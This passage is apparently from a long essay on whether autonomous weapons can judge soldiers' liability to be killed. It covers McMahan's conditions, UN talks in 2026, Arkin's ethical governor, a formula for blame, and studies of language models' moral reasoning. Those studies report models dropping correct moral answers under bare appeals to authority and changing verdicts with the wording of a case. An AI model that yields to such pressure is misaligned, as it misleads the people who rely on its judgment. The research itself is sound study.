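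Wood thinks it would probably be illegal to build such a machine to kill. Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, states that it is enough to disable the enemy's men. Wood also cites a 1997 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which proposed that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if more than 25 per cent of the people it hits die in the field. A machine that aimed very accurately at heads and chests might well kill a higher proportion.

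Wood accepts that killing may sometimes be the only way to achieve an important goal, and proposes that the machine then ask a human for permission. But he also lets people give blanket permission in advance, because waiting for an answer could be dangerous. A commander who did this at the start of every mission would in effect have a lethal autonomous weapon.

The argument assumes that machines built to disable would be about as effective as machines built to kill. Wood concedes that he has no direct answer to anyone who denies this. If lethal machines fight better, the principle of necessity does not rule them out, as long as the harm they do is proportionate. He argues instead that the burden of proof lies with governments, since Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. Governments would have to show that lethality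 brought a significant advantage and that a human could not make the decision to kill.

Governments could probably show the first of these in many cases. A man shot in the leg may go on shooting, and a drone carrying explosives cannot target only his leg. In Wood's own example of the command centre, the drone is the better weapon even though it kills every soldier in the building.

Still, necessity has a practical advantage over liability, because it restrains the machine equally whether the soldier is a conscript or a volunteer, and whichever side is just. But this also means it does not distinguish between soldiers who are liable to harm and those who are not. Even a bullet in the knee wrongs a soldier who is not liable to any harm. And when only killing will stop a threat, necessity protects the abducted child no better than a willing adult.

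### The contract between combatants

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins accept the moral equality of combatants, yet conclude that autonomous weapons wrong the soldiers they kill. Their argument starts from a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries. A tourist, for example, has to obey the local police because otherwise they could not protect the people around her. She gives up certain claims against the police, which gives them a permission they would not otherwise have.

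They think something similar happens in war. A soldier gives up his claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, provided that they follow the rules of war and serve a basically just state, one that largely respects the rights of its inhabitants. In return, he gains permission to attack them. Volunteers tacitly accept this contract when they enlist. It has to cover both sides because no authority exists to decide which of them is in the right.

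A soldier can give such a permission only to someone capable of having duties. Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine is not, even if it follows the rules of war perfectly. It has no life or projects of its own to value, so it cannot appreciate what another person's life is worth to him, and it cannot understand the rules as moral rules. An officer also cannot pass his own permission on to the machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's financial records may not send them to another firm. A soldier wounded by a machine can therefore reasonably resent the officer who deployed it, though he would have no reason to resent an enemy soldier who wounded him.

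If this is right, the choice between moral liability and the law of war hardly matters, because the machine may not attack soldiers under either. But the argument has acknowledged limits. It covers volunteers and leaves conscripts for another occasion. It is not a full defence of combatant equality, and its main aim is to explain why so many people find killing by robots repugnant. It also leaves open whether the objection outweighs the lives that such weapons might save.

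The contract also implies, oddly, that a soldier killed by a crude homing missile would have no complaint, but that he would have one if a careful machine had first checked that he was not trying to surrender. Skerker and colleagues grant that an officer who uses a simple weapon still does the targeting himself, so he does not breach the contract. He breaches it only when he uses a machine sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war by itself.

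Revisionists can reject the contract because, on McMahan's view, liability comes from what a person has done, not from any agreement. If a machine shot the murderer on a killing spree instead of a police officer doing so, it is hard to believe that he could complain that the machine did not appreciate the value of his life. So the objection based on the contract is more serious for a machine that applies the law of war, which relies on the equality of combatants, than for one that correctly applies moral liability.

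### What governments require

In late 2026, governments still regulate autonomous weapons mainly through the existing law of war. Russia and the United States are among those that consider it sufficient, as Reuters reported in ThePrint in March. Others want new rules, partly because the existing law binds states and individuals, not machines.

A UN group of governmental experts has spent three years discussing possible new rules. In August, the ICRC (2026) commented on the group's draft report. One paragraph of the draft would have prohibited the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Other paragraphs called for human judgement and control, and for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

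The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold describes the report as heavily watered down. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regrets that it does not reflect all the progress the group had made, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards. At the review conference in November, the states that wanted a treaty also gave up a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", so the agreed text does not say what the future instrument should contain.

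Existing law requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. An operator who launches an autonomous weapon chooses only a category of target, and the weapon finds the individual target later. Sari concludes that the operator cannot complete the duty before launch. The ICRC suggests that the operator must complete it by then, and holds that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine.

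These rules protect a soldier who has surrendered, has been captured, or is too badly wounded or ill to defend himself, regardless of his responsibility for the war or any excuse he has for fighting in it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 draft from the UN discussions that would have obliged states to ensure "human responsibility and accountability", but this refers to the people behind the weapon, not its targets. Lawyers also call a target "liable to attack" when they mean only that attacking it is lawful, so a designer who took the definition of liability from a legal text would get the wrong concept.

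The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. This proposal, which is close to one of Eggert's suggestions, would remove the need for most machine judgments about individual liability, but not all, because a tank usually has a crew.

Until states agree on something of this kind, a machine that applied moral liability in place of the law of war would sometimes act illegally, for instance by attacking a civilian because he was highly responsible for an unjust war. But a machine that obeyed the law could also legally hold its fire against people who were probably not liable, or only slightly liable. The law permits the patrol, or a machine they send ahead, to shoot the conscript at the checkpoint, but does not require it.

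## Writing the distinctions as rules

To avoid firing on people who are probably not liable, a machine needs a test for liability. Designers can write the test as explicit rules, which is the older approach, or train a system on examples. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

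### The ethical governor

The governor was a program between the part of the robot that proposed attacks and the weapons that carried them out. It held a list of prohibitions, mainly from the law of war, and a list of obligations from the rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell soldiers on a particular mission when to use force. An attack could go ahead only if it broke no prohibition and at least one obligation required it.

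Each rule was a short logical formula. Under the rule protecting cultural property, for example, the governor blocked an attack if the robot had identified a target and the target was close to a cultural landmark. If no prohibition applied, the governor searched the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least damage. It then checked whether that damage was acceptable given the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5.

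Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one test the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would destroy the convoy and spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

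This system made no allowance for individual excuse. The robot classified a person as a combatant or a non-combatant, with a figure for the certainty of the classification, and a combatant could change category only by surrendering or being wounded. The governor would have treated the 17-year-old conscript at the checkpoint like a willing volunteer. Arkin intended this, because he wanted robots to follow the law of war, which also treats conscripts and volunteers alike. Schieman (2022) explains in *LAWS and the Law* that Arkin wanted robots to obey that law more reliably than soldiers do. Arkin cited a US Army survey in which soldiers back from Iraq showed a tolerance for abuse and torture.

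Even for the law of war, the formulas left out much of the difficult judgment. "Target identified" was a single input, but Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that whether someone is a combatant depends on context, and often on politics. In many war zones, men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A tank may be decommissioned and sitting in a playground, and armed foreigners may be neutral peacekeepers. The number of civilian deaths permissible in an attack depends on what the attack would achieve, what else could achieve it, and whether the chance will come again. The governor received the answers to such questions as labels and scores. Rules for moral liability could easily have the same problem, with clear formulas whose inputs already assume answers to the hard questions.

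### McMahan's conditions as a formula

McMahan's four conditions for liability to be killed translate easily into something a programmer would recognise. If *p* is a person and *t* is a threat, then:

**LIABLE(p, t) = UNJUST(t) AND RESPONSIBLE(p, t) AND NECESSARY(p, t) AND PROPORTIONATE(p, t)**

LIABLE(p, t) means that *p* is liable to be killed to avert *t*. The last two terms mean that killing *p* is necessary to avert *t* and that it is proportionate. *Duty and Liability* introduces the four conditions as necessary. The formula also makes them jointly sufficient, because a program has to return an answer when all of them hold.

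The terms look alike on the page, but they take different kinds of value, and each contains a moral judgment that the formula does not make:

| Term | Kind of value | Judgment it contains |
|---|---|---|
| UNJUST | Yes or no | Whether the person under threat is liable to the harm |
| RESPONSIBLE | A degree, with a threshold | How much awareness of risk is enough, and which causal contributions count |
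| NECESSARY | A comparison of harms and probabilities | How much extra risk a defender must accept in order to spare the attacker |
| PROPORTIONATE | A comparison of harms | How much harm to this person matters, given how responsible he is |

UNJUST makes the definition circular, although it seems the simplest. A threat is unjust if the person it threatens is not liable to the harm, so the program has to work out one person's liability before it can work out another's. Suppose a murderer attacks a woman and she fights back, so that each threatens the other. The formula is then consistent with two opposite answers. If we assume she is not liable, his threat is unjust, so he is liable. Her threat to him is therefore not unjust, and she is not liable, as we assumed. If we assume instead that she is liable, his threat is not unjust, so he is not liable. Her threat to him is therefore unjust,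 and she is liable, again as we assumed.

A program could avoid this problem by taking the threats in chronological order. Before the attack the woman threatened nobody, so she was not liable, and the program can derive the right answer from that. The order of events helps less in war, because a country may be justified in striking first at an army about to invade it, and many wars grow out of older wrongs on both sides. Somebody therefore has to tell the program which side has a just cause, and the program can use the formula only to derive what follows from that.

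The formula also gets the tactical bomber wrong. The civilians he endangers are not liable, so he poses an unjust threat, and he is responsible for it. If shooting him down is necessary and proportionate, the program will classify him as liable. McMahan says he is not, because he has an objective justification for dropping the bomb. In McMahan's statement of the conditions, the word "wrongfully" excludes such cases. A programmer would have to add a fifth term, NOT JUSTIFIED(p, t), and then specify what justifies killing civilians as a side effect, which requires a good deal of moral theory.

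Responsibility is both a condition in the formula and a factor in how much harm is proportionate. If the program recorded it only as yes or no, a barely responsible child and a willing adult would both come out as "yes", and the proportionality test would treat them as equally responsible. So RESPONSIBLE has to return a number as well as a yes or no. It also needs a threshold, and much of Lazar's responsibility dilemma is about where to set it.

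NECESSARY depends on the attacker's equipment as well as on the target. On McMahan's view, a guard could be liable to be killed by a patrol with rifles but not by a robot that could safely disarm him. The program would need an accurate list of what the attacker's side could do.

A program needs more than a correct value for LIABLE to decide whether to fire. If it treated "not liable" as "never harm", it would forbid killings that a lesser-evil justification permits, so it needs separate rules for those cases.

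### A formula for blame

One possible source for the responsibility number is a 2018 paper by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* defines a "degree of blameworthiness" between 0 and 1, which compares what a person did with what he could have done instead.

The calculation starts with how much his act raised the chance of the bad outcome. If he could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life, though, we don't usually blame him for the stranger's death, so the definition includes a discount for the cost of the alternative:

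**blameworthiness = rise in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N**

If the alternative would have cost him no more than what he did, there is no discount. If he had several alternatives, we calculate a score for each and take the highest. The constant *N* has to be larger than the cost of any action open to him, and the larger it is, the less the cost excuses him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the size of the discount is "somewhat subjective" and expect *N* to vary with the situation.

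Suppose the conscript at the checkpoint fires on the patrol, and that this raises the chance of a death by 0.5. Refusing would have cost him 80 units more than firing, because his officers would probably have executed him. If *N* is 100, his score is 0.5 × (100 − 80) ÷ 100, or 0.1. If *N* is 400, it is 0.5 × (400 − 80) ÷ 400, or 0.4. These numbers are invented, as are those for some variations on the case:

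| Case | Score at N = 100 | Score at N = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| A guard whose officers will execute him if he refuses | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| The same guard, if he could also have aimed over the soldiers' heads | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| The same guard, on evidence that his side's war is probably just | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| A volunteer who could have refused at no cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The guard's blame is four-fifths lower than the volunteer's if *N* is 100 but only one-fifth lower if *N* is 400. The difference depends only on how much we think the threat of death excuses killing, which is what the judges in the Erdemović case disagreed about. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, which is roughly like choosing an enormous *N*, so that the cost of refusing hardly counts. Someone who thinks we cannot expect anybody to accept death would choose an *N* barely above the cost of dying. But *N* must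 always be larger than that cost, so duress alone can never reduce the score to zero. The formula therefore rules out duress as a complete excuse, which Cassese would have disputed.

*N* also has to reflect how serious the harm is, because nothing else in the formula does. A bank clerk forced at gunpoint to hand over money could have the same score as one forced at gunpoint to shoot a customer, if both faced the same threat and each act was certain to cause the loss or the death. To get different answers, a designer would have to choose a much larger *N* for killing than for giving away money.

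In the second row of the table, the guard could also have pretended to obey by aiming over the soldiers' heads. Suppose this would have made a death less likely by 0.4 and cost him 30 units, because an officer might have noticed. At *N* = 100 that alternative gives a score of 0.28, so his blame almost triples. A programmer who forgot to list the option would excuse him far too much. If somebody had forced his finger down on the trigger, he would have had no alternative to compare, and his score would be zero. Whoever builds the model decides what counts as an option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point about a person with a gun to his head, who acts intentionally if the model includes the option of letting himself be killed, but not otherwise.

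A mistaken belief changes the chance of harm used in the formula. Suppose the outcome that matters is the death of somebody who is not liable, and the guard's evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that his country's war is just. On that evidence, firing raises the chance of a wrongful death by only 0.1, which gives the scores in the third row. But a designer need not use the probabilities that a person actually believed. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a doctor gives a drug to a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read the warning against it in the drug's literature. They say we should use the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. To do the same for the guard, a designer must decide how hard a conscript should try to find out whether his war is just, which the formula does not specify.

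Youth has no separate term. Costs can include mental effort and emotional strain, so a designer could assign a higher cost to refusing an order for a frightened adolescent than for an adult, but someone would again have to supply the figure.

### What the score leaves out

A guard who fires only because his officers will shoot him if he refuses gets the same score as a guard who wants to kill the soldiers but whose officers would also have shot him for refusing. Many armies punish soldiers who refuse to fight, so many enthusiastic soldiers would be partly excused for duress.

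Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of intention distinguishes these guards. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his act not affected that outcome. If the reluctant guard's safety were assured, he would not fire, so he intends only to save himself. The enthusiastic guard would fire anyway, so he intends the deaths too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave intention and blameworthiness as separate components of moral responsibility. A system that used both would need a rule for combining them, and it is not clear what that rule should be.

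The score also depends on what other people would have done. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people are about to die, and someone can pull a lever that would probably save the sixth but cannot save the other five. If he doesn't pull it, he is to some degree blameworthy for the sixth death but not for the others. This fits Cassese's view of a man in a firing squad who shoots prisoners the others would have shot anyway. But an eager member of the squad would also score zero for those deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for a poisoner whose victim was certain to be killed some other way, though they add that such certainty is unrealistic.

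Something similar happens in large groups. If a fleet overfishes, each boat makes little difference to the collapse of the stock, so each fisherman's score may be tiny. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting". They suggest scoring the fleet as a single agent, which gives a result close to 1, but they leave how to divide the blame to further research. Likewise, if each soldier's service makes almost no difference to whether an unjust invasion succeeds, his score for its success will be close to zero, and a program that relied on the score would classify hardly anybody as responsible.

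The biggest limitation for this purpose is that the score measures blame rather than liability. If a conscientious driver's trip raises the chance of a pedestrian's death by one in a million, his score cannot be higher than 0.000001. But McMahan holds that he is liable to be killed if nothing else will save her. The tactical bomber scores highly for the civilians' deaths, because they would probably have lived if he had stayed at home, but McMahan says he is not liable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that their "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible", since their definition makes someone who diverts a trolley from five people to one fully blameworthy for that one death.

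Even as a measure of responsibility, the score doesn't fit McMahan's theory. He asks who chose to run the risk that has turned into a threat, while the score depends on how large the risk was beforehand. Putting the score into Bazargan's formula for partial liability would give the driver 0.0001 per cent of the responsibility instead of 5 per cent, and he would be liable to almost nothing. This would come close to deciding the philosophical dispute in favour of those who require culpability, though a programmer could think of it as a technical choice about how to measure responsibility.

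### Objections to writing morality down

Schieman gives three reasons why it is hard for a machine to follow the law of war, and all of them apply to rules about liability. One is that there are many kinds of rule. Some leave nothing to interpret, such as an instruction to write 0 whenever the value is 1, while others, such as "treat people with respect", cover countless narrower rules without listing them. Some rules require an action and others only permit it, as the rules of chess permit castling. Liability belongs with the permissions, because it removes one objection to killing someone but does not require anybody to kill him. The ethical governor had only prohibitions and obligations, so a programmer who added liability to it would have to avoid encoding it as an obligation.

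Another difficulty is vague language. Additional Protocol I requires forces fighting at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. How much this demands depends on the meaning of "reasonable", which varies with social norms. Similarly, when Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he means something like "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", and he finds it hard to state all the exceptions. He could say "unless it is strictly necessary", but that is also vague. NECESSARY(p, t) has the same problem, even though it is written in formal notation.

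Schieman's remaining difficulty is that rules have to be read together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". A US Army manual of 1956 interprets this as a ban on assassination, which nobody could learn from that word alone. Rules can also conflict. The red cross emblem protects medical vehicles, but in some campaigns against insurgents, orders have allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care. Fighters have often used such vehicles to recover weapons, but some of the vehicles may have been helping the wounded, whom the emblem exists to protect. For liability, the guard's duress counts for less if he joined a unit that he knew was committing crimes, and the question of excuse does not arise if his side's cause is just.

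Schieman thinks people underestimate how hard this is because they follow rules so easily themselves, but does not consider any of it impossible. Language models that can read principles written in ordinary words reduce the need to define every term in advance, though the judgment then happens inside the model instead of in the rule.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser go further. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out their argument:

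1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that we could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the second step they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a code of conduct was, there would be situations where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Steele and Heinze similarly argue in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons* that morality is too ambiguous for the predetermined rules an autonomous weapon would need.

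The debate about liability gives McDowell some support. Thomson's criterion seems to give the wrong result for the falling man, the culpability criterion for the driver, and McMahan's four conditions, read mechanically, for the bomber. Each time, defenders of the rule have added an exception or rejected the intuition. But philosophers disagree about the driver and the falling man, so these cases don't show that there is a shared judgment that rules can't capture. And an incomplete code can still be useful. If a machine at a checkpoint dealt only with armed guards, a fairly short list of exceptions might cover nearly everyone it met.

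The Philosophical Disquisitions post doubts both premises. It says the claim that morality cannot be codified is plausible but very uncertain, and points out that the argument ignores machine learning, in which a system works out its own principles from examples. If that is right, the argument counts against rule-based systems but not learned ones.

A machine might also behave better than a soldier without exercising any moral judgment. In the post's example, a soldier who understands morality works slowly and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine that understands nothing picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to insist on sending the soldier. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede some of this, but reply that just war theory requires people to fight for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do. They think this counts heavily against autonomous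 weapons, though other considerations could outweigh it. The objection matters less for a program that only advises a commander, who can still act for his own reasons.

### The case for rules

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that anyone who believes in the rule of law should want machines to apply the law as far as possible. Laws exist so that everyone lives under the same principles, impartially applied. People are biased, tired and weak-willed, and cannot foresee everything their principles imply. Programmers have the same failings, but they can work without time pressure and have their work checked by colleagues, overseers and groups with different interests. A committee could debate *N* for months, whereas a soldier who sees the guard raise his rifle has perhaps a second to decide.

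MacIntosh also observes that nobody has to master the whole of morality. Police officers, judges and legislators each have a limited job, and a machine would need only enough morality to do its own. This is less reassuring for liability than for simple matters like parking fines, because the parts of a liability judgment depend on each other. Different officials could decide which side is just, set *N*, and list the available tactics, but the program would still have to combine their answers correctly.

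To show how a machine could apply an ambiguous rule, MacIntosh imagines one that sentences offenders according to their remorse, which a human interviewer has rated from one to ten. People's own standards may be no finer than this scale, and MacIntosh suggests that "good enough is all that law ever is". A similarly coarse scale for duress might be acceptable for the same reason.

MacIntosh also suggests that where several interpretations of the law are defensible, a machine could pick one at random and then assemble the arguments for it. If nobody knew the choice was random, the verdict might seem sound. Random choice is much harder to accept when the verdict is about whether to kill somebody. Two guards in identical positions could get different answers, even though the main reason for using a machine was to treat like cases impartially.

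MacIntosh also accepts that understanding the law includes knowing when to break it, and doubts that another law always specifies when. A machine that followed its rules blindly would therefore sometimes go wrong. How much this matters depends on what the rules are for. If the machine obeys the law of war and uses liability only as a further reason to hold fire, a missing excuse leaves the guard no worse off than he would be under the law alone, but an excuse that is too generous could get members of the patrol killed.

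Rules are also easier to inspect. In the ethical governor, every rule came with a plain-language description and a note of its source. When the governor blocked an attack, it reported which rule had blocked it, and two people had to approve any change to the rules drawn from the law of war. If a machine with explicit rules killed someone it should have spared, an investigator could look up whether it had the wrong age for him or gave duress too little weight. Schieman doubts that anyone could do this for a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks. He thinks it would at best learn something very like the rule against targeting civilians, and nobody could be sure it had learned the rule itself.

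Consistency is a related advantage. If a formula has no term for a guard's name or language, those facts cannot change its answer unless they affect one of the inputs, for instance because the software that estimates his age is less accurate for some ethnic groups. But morally important facts that nobody thought to include cannot change the answer either. If no term covers drugs, the program will treat a drugged soldier as though he were sober.

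Finally, people can argue about a written rule one term at a time. A lawyer who thinks *N* = 400 is too harsh on conscripts can say so, and someone who disagrees can ask how she would treat a volunteer whose officers would also have shot him for refusing. They can discuss duress without first settling what makes a cause just. The numbers may seem more precise than they are, since the guard's score of 0.1 is only as accurate as the guesses behind it, but they show which guesses people need to argue about. Governments would have to publish the rules for people to have these arguments in public, and a government that keeps its rules of engagement secret may well want to keep *N* secret too.

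## Learning the distinctions from examples

A learned system can respond to any fact in the description of a case, including facts its developers never thought of. It therefore doesn't need a separate term for every excuse, as a program built from explicit rules does. For the same reason, it can respond to things that shouldn't matter, such as how someone tells the story.

### How a language model acquires moral judgment

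A large language model first learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Much of that text is about people judging each other, so a model that has learned which facts people treat as excuses will better predict how a court report or a war memoir continues. Developers then train the model to answer questions, partly by asking people to compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model towards the kind they prefer. Some developers also write down principles and train the model on answers that follow them.

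Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that until recently most people expected this to be much harder and thought designers would have to program a moral theory, infer values from people's choices, or discover a machine equivalent of human moral learning. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a system trained specifically on people's judgments about everyday situations. General models now make such judgments although nobody built them for that purpose.

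A model like this can learn what "duress" means from examples rather than a definition. Its training text includes criminal cases that use the word and stories that describe duress without naming it, such as those about bank clerks with guns to their heads or armies that shot deserters. So if a question mentions that a conscript's daughters are staying at his commander's house, the model may treat this as a threat even if nothing in the question calls it one.

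The disadvantage is that the text uses the same word in different senses. Lawyers ask whether duress is a defence to a charge, while philosophers ask whether it makes someone less liable to be killed. The problem is worse for "liable", since most people who use the word are probably writing about lawsuits. A user who asks whether the conscript at the checkpoint is liable could get an answer about war crimes trials.

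### Listing considerations and weighing them

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) tests how models reason about moral dilemmas rather than which verdict they reach. Fifty-three people with doctorates or professional experience related to moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, describing what a good analysis should include or avoid. They weighted each criterion by importance, and another model then checked which criteria an answer satisfied.

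Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only about 48 per cent of those about explaining how different considerations bear on each other. Higher scores in mathematics or programming did not predict higher scores on this test.

Zhu and Lazar think the test makes models look worse than they are. They gave models the experts' task of writing the criteria. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the human lists contained, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72 per cent. The models could often list considerations that they left out of their answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the human lists broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

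But very small models did almost as well. Llama 3.2 3B wrote lists that covered 81 per cent of the human ones, though its ordinary answers scored only 54 per cent. If a model that small can write a nearly complete list, listing considerations can't be the hard part of moral judgment. Zhu and Lazar agree that weighing considerations is a more advanced ability than identifying them. Almost any model would mention duress, age and mistaken belief in the case of the conscript at the checkpoint, but the patrol needs to know how much risk to accept for his sake.

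### When the wording changes the verdict

A verdict about liability should stay the same if only the wording of the case changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite each post in eleven ways without changing the underlying conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B) then judged who was at fault. The researchers also varied the instructions for a smaller sample.

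| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A small irrelevant edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A retelling without the forum's slang, in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| A request to explain before giving the verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions, moved to the part of the prompt that developers use | 22.5% |
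| No instruction to judge at all | 55.0% |

The models gave different verdicts on an unchanged post between 4 and 13 per cent of the time, so the irrelevant edits had little or no effect, but the retellings clearly had one. The original posts were already in the first person, and retellings that stayed in the first person still changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for those in the third person. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from dropping the forum's style, and only a little from the change of narrator, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the retellings as changes in point of view. An intelligence report and a letter from a conscript's mother could describe the same facts and differ in style at least as much.

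The models were also less consistent when blame was shared. Verdicts that everybody was at fault changed 50.6 per cent of the time under the rewrites, compared with 8.9 per cent for verdicts that blamed only the other party. Responsibility in war is usually shared, for example between a conscript, the officers who threatened him and the government that lied to him.

When narrators defended themselves, the share of verdicts against them rose by 1.9 percentage points across all the posts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody, but switched to blaming him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

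This is a worry for anyone who has to plead an excuse to a machine, because his liability shouldn't depend on how well he words it. But the effect is small, and in some cases it has an innocent explanation. Some of the edits also removed a sign of remorse, such as "I felt bad for blowing up", and remorse may be relevant to blame. The narrators were also claiming a justification, whereas someone pleading duress admits that what he did was wrong but says he had a terrible choice. The study did not test that kind of plea.

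Irrelevant emotional material can also affect a model's judgment. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw et al., 2026) found that adding irrelevant negative material to a case made models more disapproving of other people's behaviour. If the conscript's file also described an unrelated atrocity, a model might judge him more harshly.

### When relevant facts change

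Stability alone isn't enough, since a model that called everyone liable would be perfectly stable. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang's leader when that is the only way to save its hostages, and added details known to affect people's judgments. These details spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into family.

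Nearly all of the 22 models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a small survey, 132 people moved in the same direction. The people responded most when the victims were close to them, while explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers when people changed theirs.

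None of these details affects whether the gang leader is liable, because he is responsible for the threat to the hostages whether they are strangers or your children. But the models were choosing an action, not judging his liability, and some philosophers think you may do more to save your family than to save strangers, so the study can't separate a mistake about his liability from a defensible view about what you may do for your family. It also counts killing him as breaking the rule "Do not kill", although on McMahan's view he has probably lost his right not to be killed.

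Sauter and Schirmer also made a model more or less sensitive to such details by altering its internal activity while it ran. A designer might use this method to adjust how strongly a model responds to duress, but would first have to know how strong the response should be.

### Pressure from the user

An officer who asks a model about the conscript may add that the army's lawyers all consider him a legitimate target. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how such remarks affected nine models on factual and moral questions with two possible answers. The remarks claimed, without giving a reason, that experts or most people favoured one answer, which was sometimes the one that the benchmark counted as correct and sometimes the other.

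On factual questions, the models corrected 40 per cent of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right answer and abandoned 32 per cent of their right answers when pushed towards a wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad. Asking the models to reason first raised both moral figures to about 51 per cent, and telling them to ignore other people's opinions cut both to about 17 per cent.

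One problem with this conclusion is that, before any pressure, the models chose the "correct" moral answer 50.3 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, pressure towards a label is no different for the model from pressure away from it. The equal figures may therefore reflect the test questions rather than any special weakness in moral judgment.

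The experiment still shows that a bare appeal to authority or popularity often changed a model's moral answer, though the rate varied widely. GPT-4o changed 13 per cent of its "correct" moral answers under pressure, and the much smaller GPT-4o mini changed 68 per cent. All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026, as are the four that judged the Reddit posts, so we can infer little about current models from the exact rates.

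### Tests on the law of war

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help in breaking the law of war, for example by attacking civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, which were easy to recognise because they were openly unlawful.

*WARBENCH* (2026) used 136 military scenarios and found that every model sometimes failed to comply with the law of war. How often a model refused to answer had no relation to how well it complied. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although some refused scenarios set elsewhere that were no more violent. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how often models choose to attack purely civilian targets and how often they choose to attack targets with both civilian and military uses, which may be lawful targets.

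A model could do well on all of these tests while giving the same answer about a drugged soldier and a willing volunteer, because the law of war treats them alike. Neither these tests nor the studies of Reddit quarrels and everyday dilemmas measure liability in McMahan's sense.

### A test with paired cases

A test of liability could start from one case and change a single fact at a time. Suppose a soldier in an invading army is about to shoot a member of a patrol that is defending its country, and only killing him will prevent it. He is sober, is fighting willingly and knows that the invasion is unjust. Thomson's criterion, the culpability criterion and McMahan's criterion all make him liable, and the law of war permits the patrol to attack him. The verdicts then come apart:

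| Fact that changes | Thomson | Culpability | McMahan | Law of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has drugged him, and he has no control over what he does | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Lawful target |
| He is firing only because his officers will otherwise execute him | Liable | Less liable, or not liable if duress removes all blame | Less liable | Lawful target |
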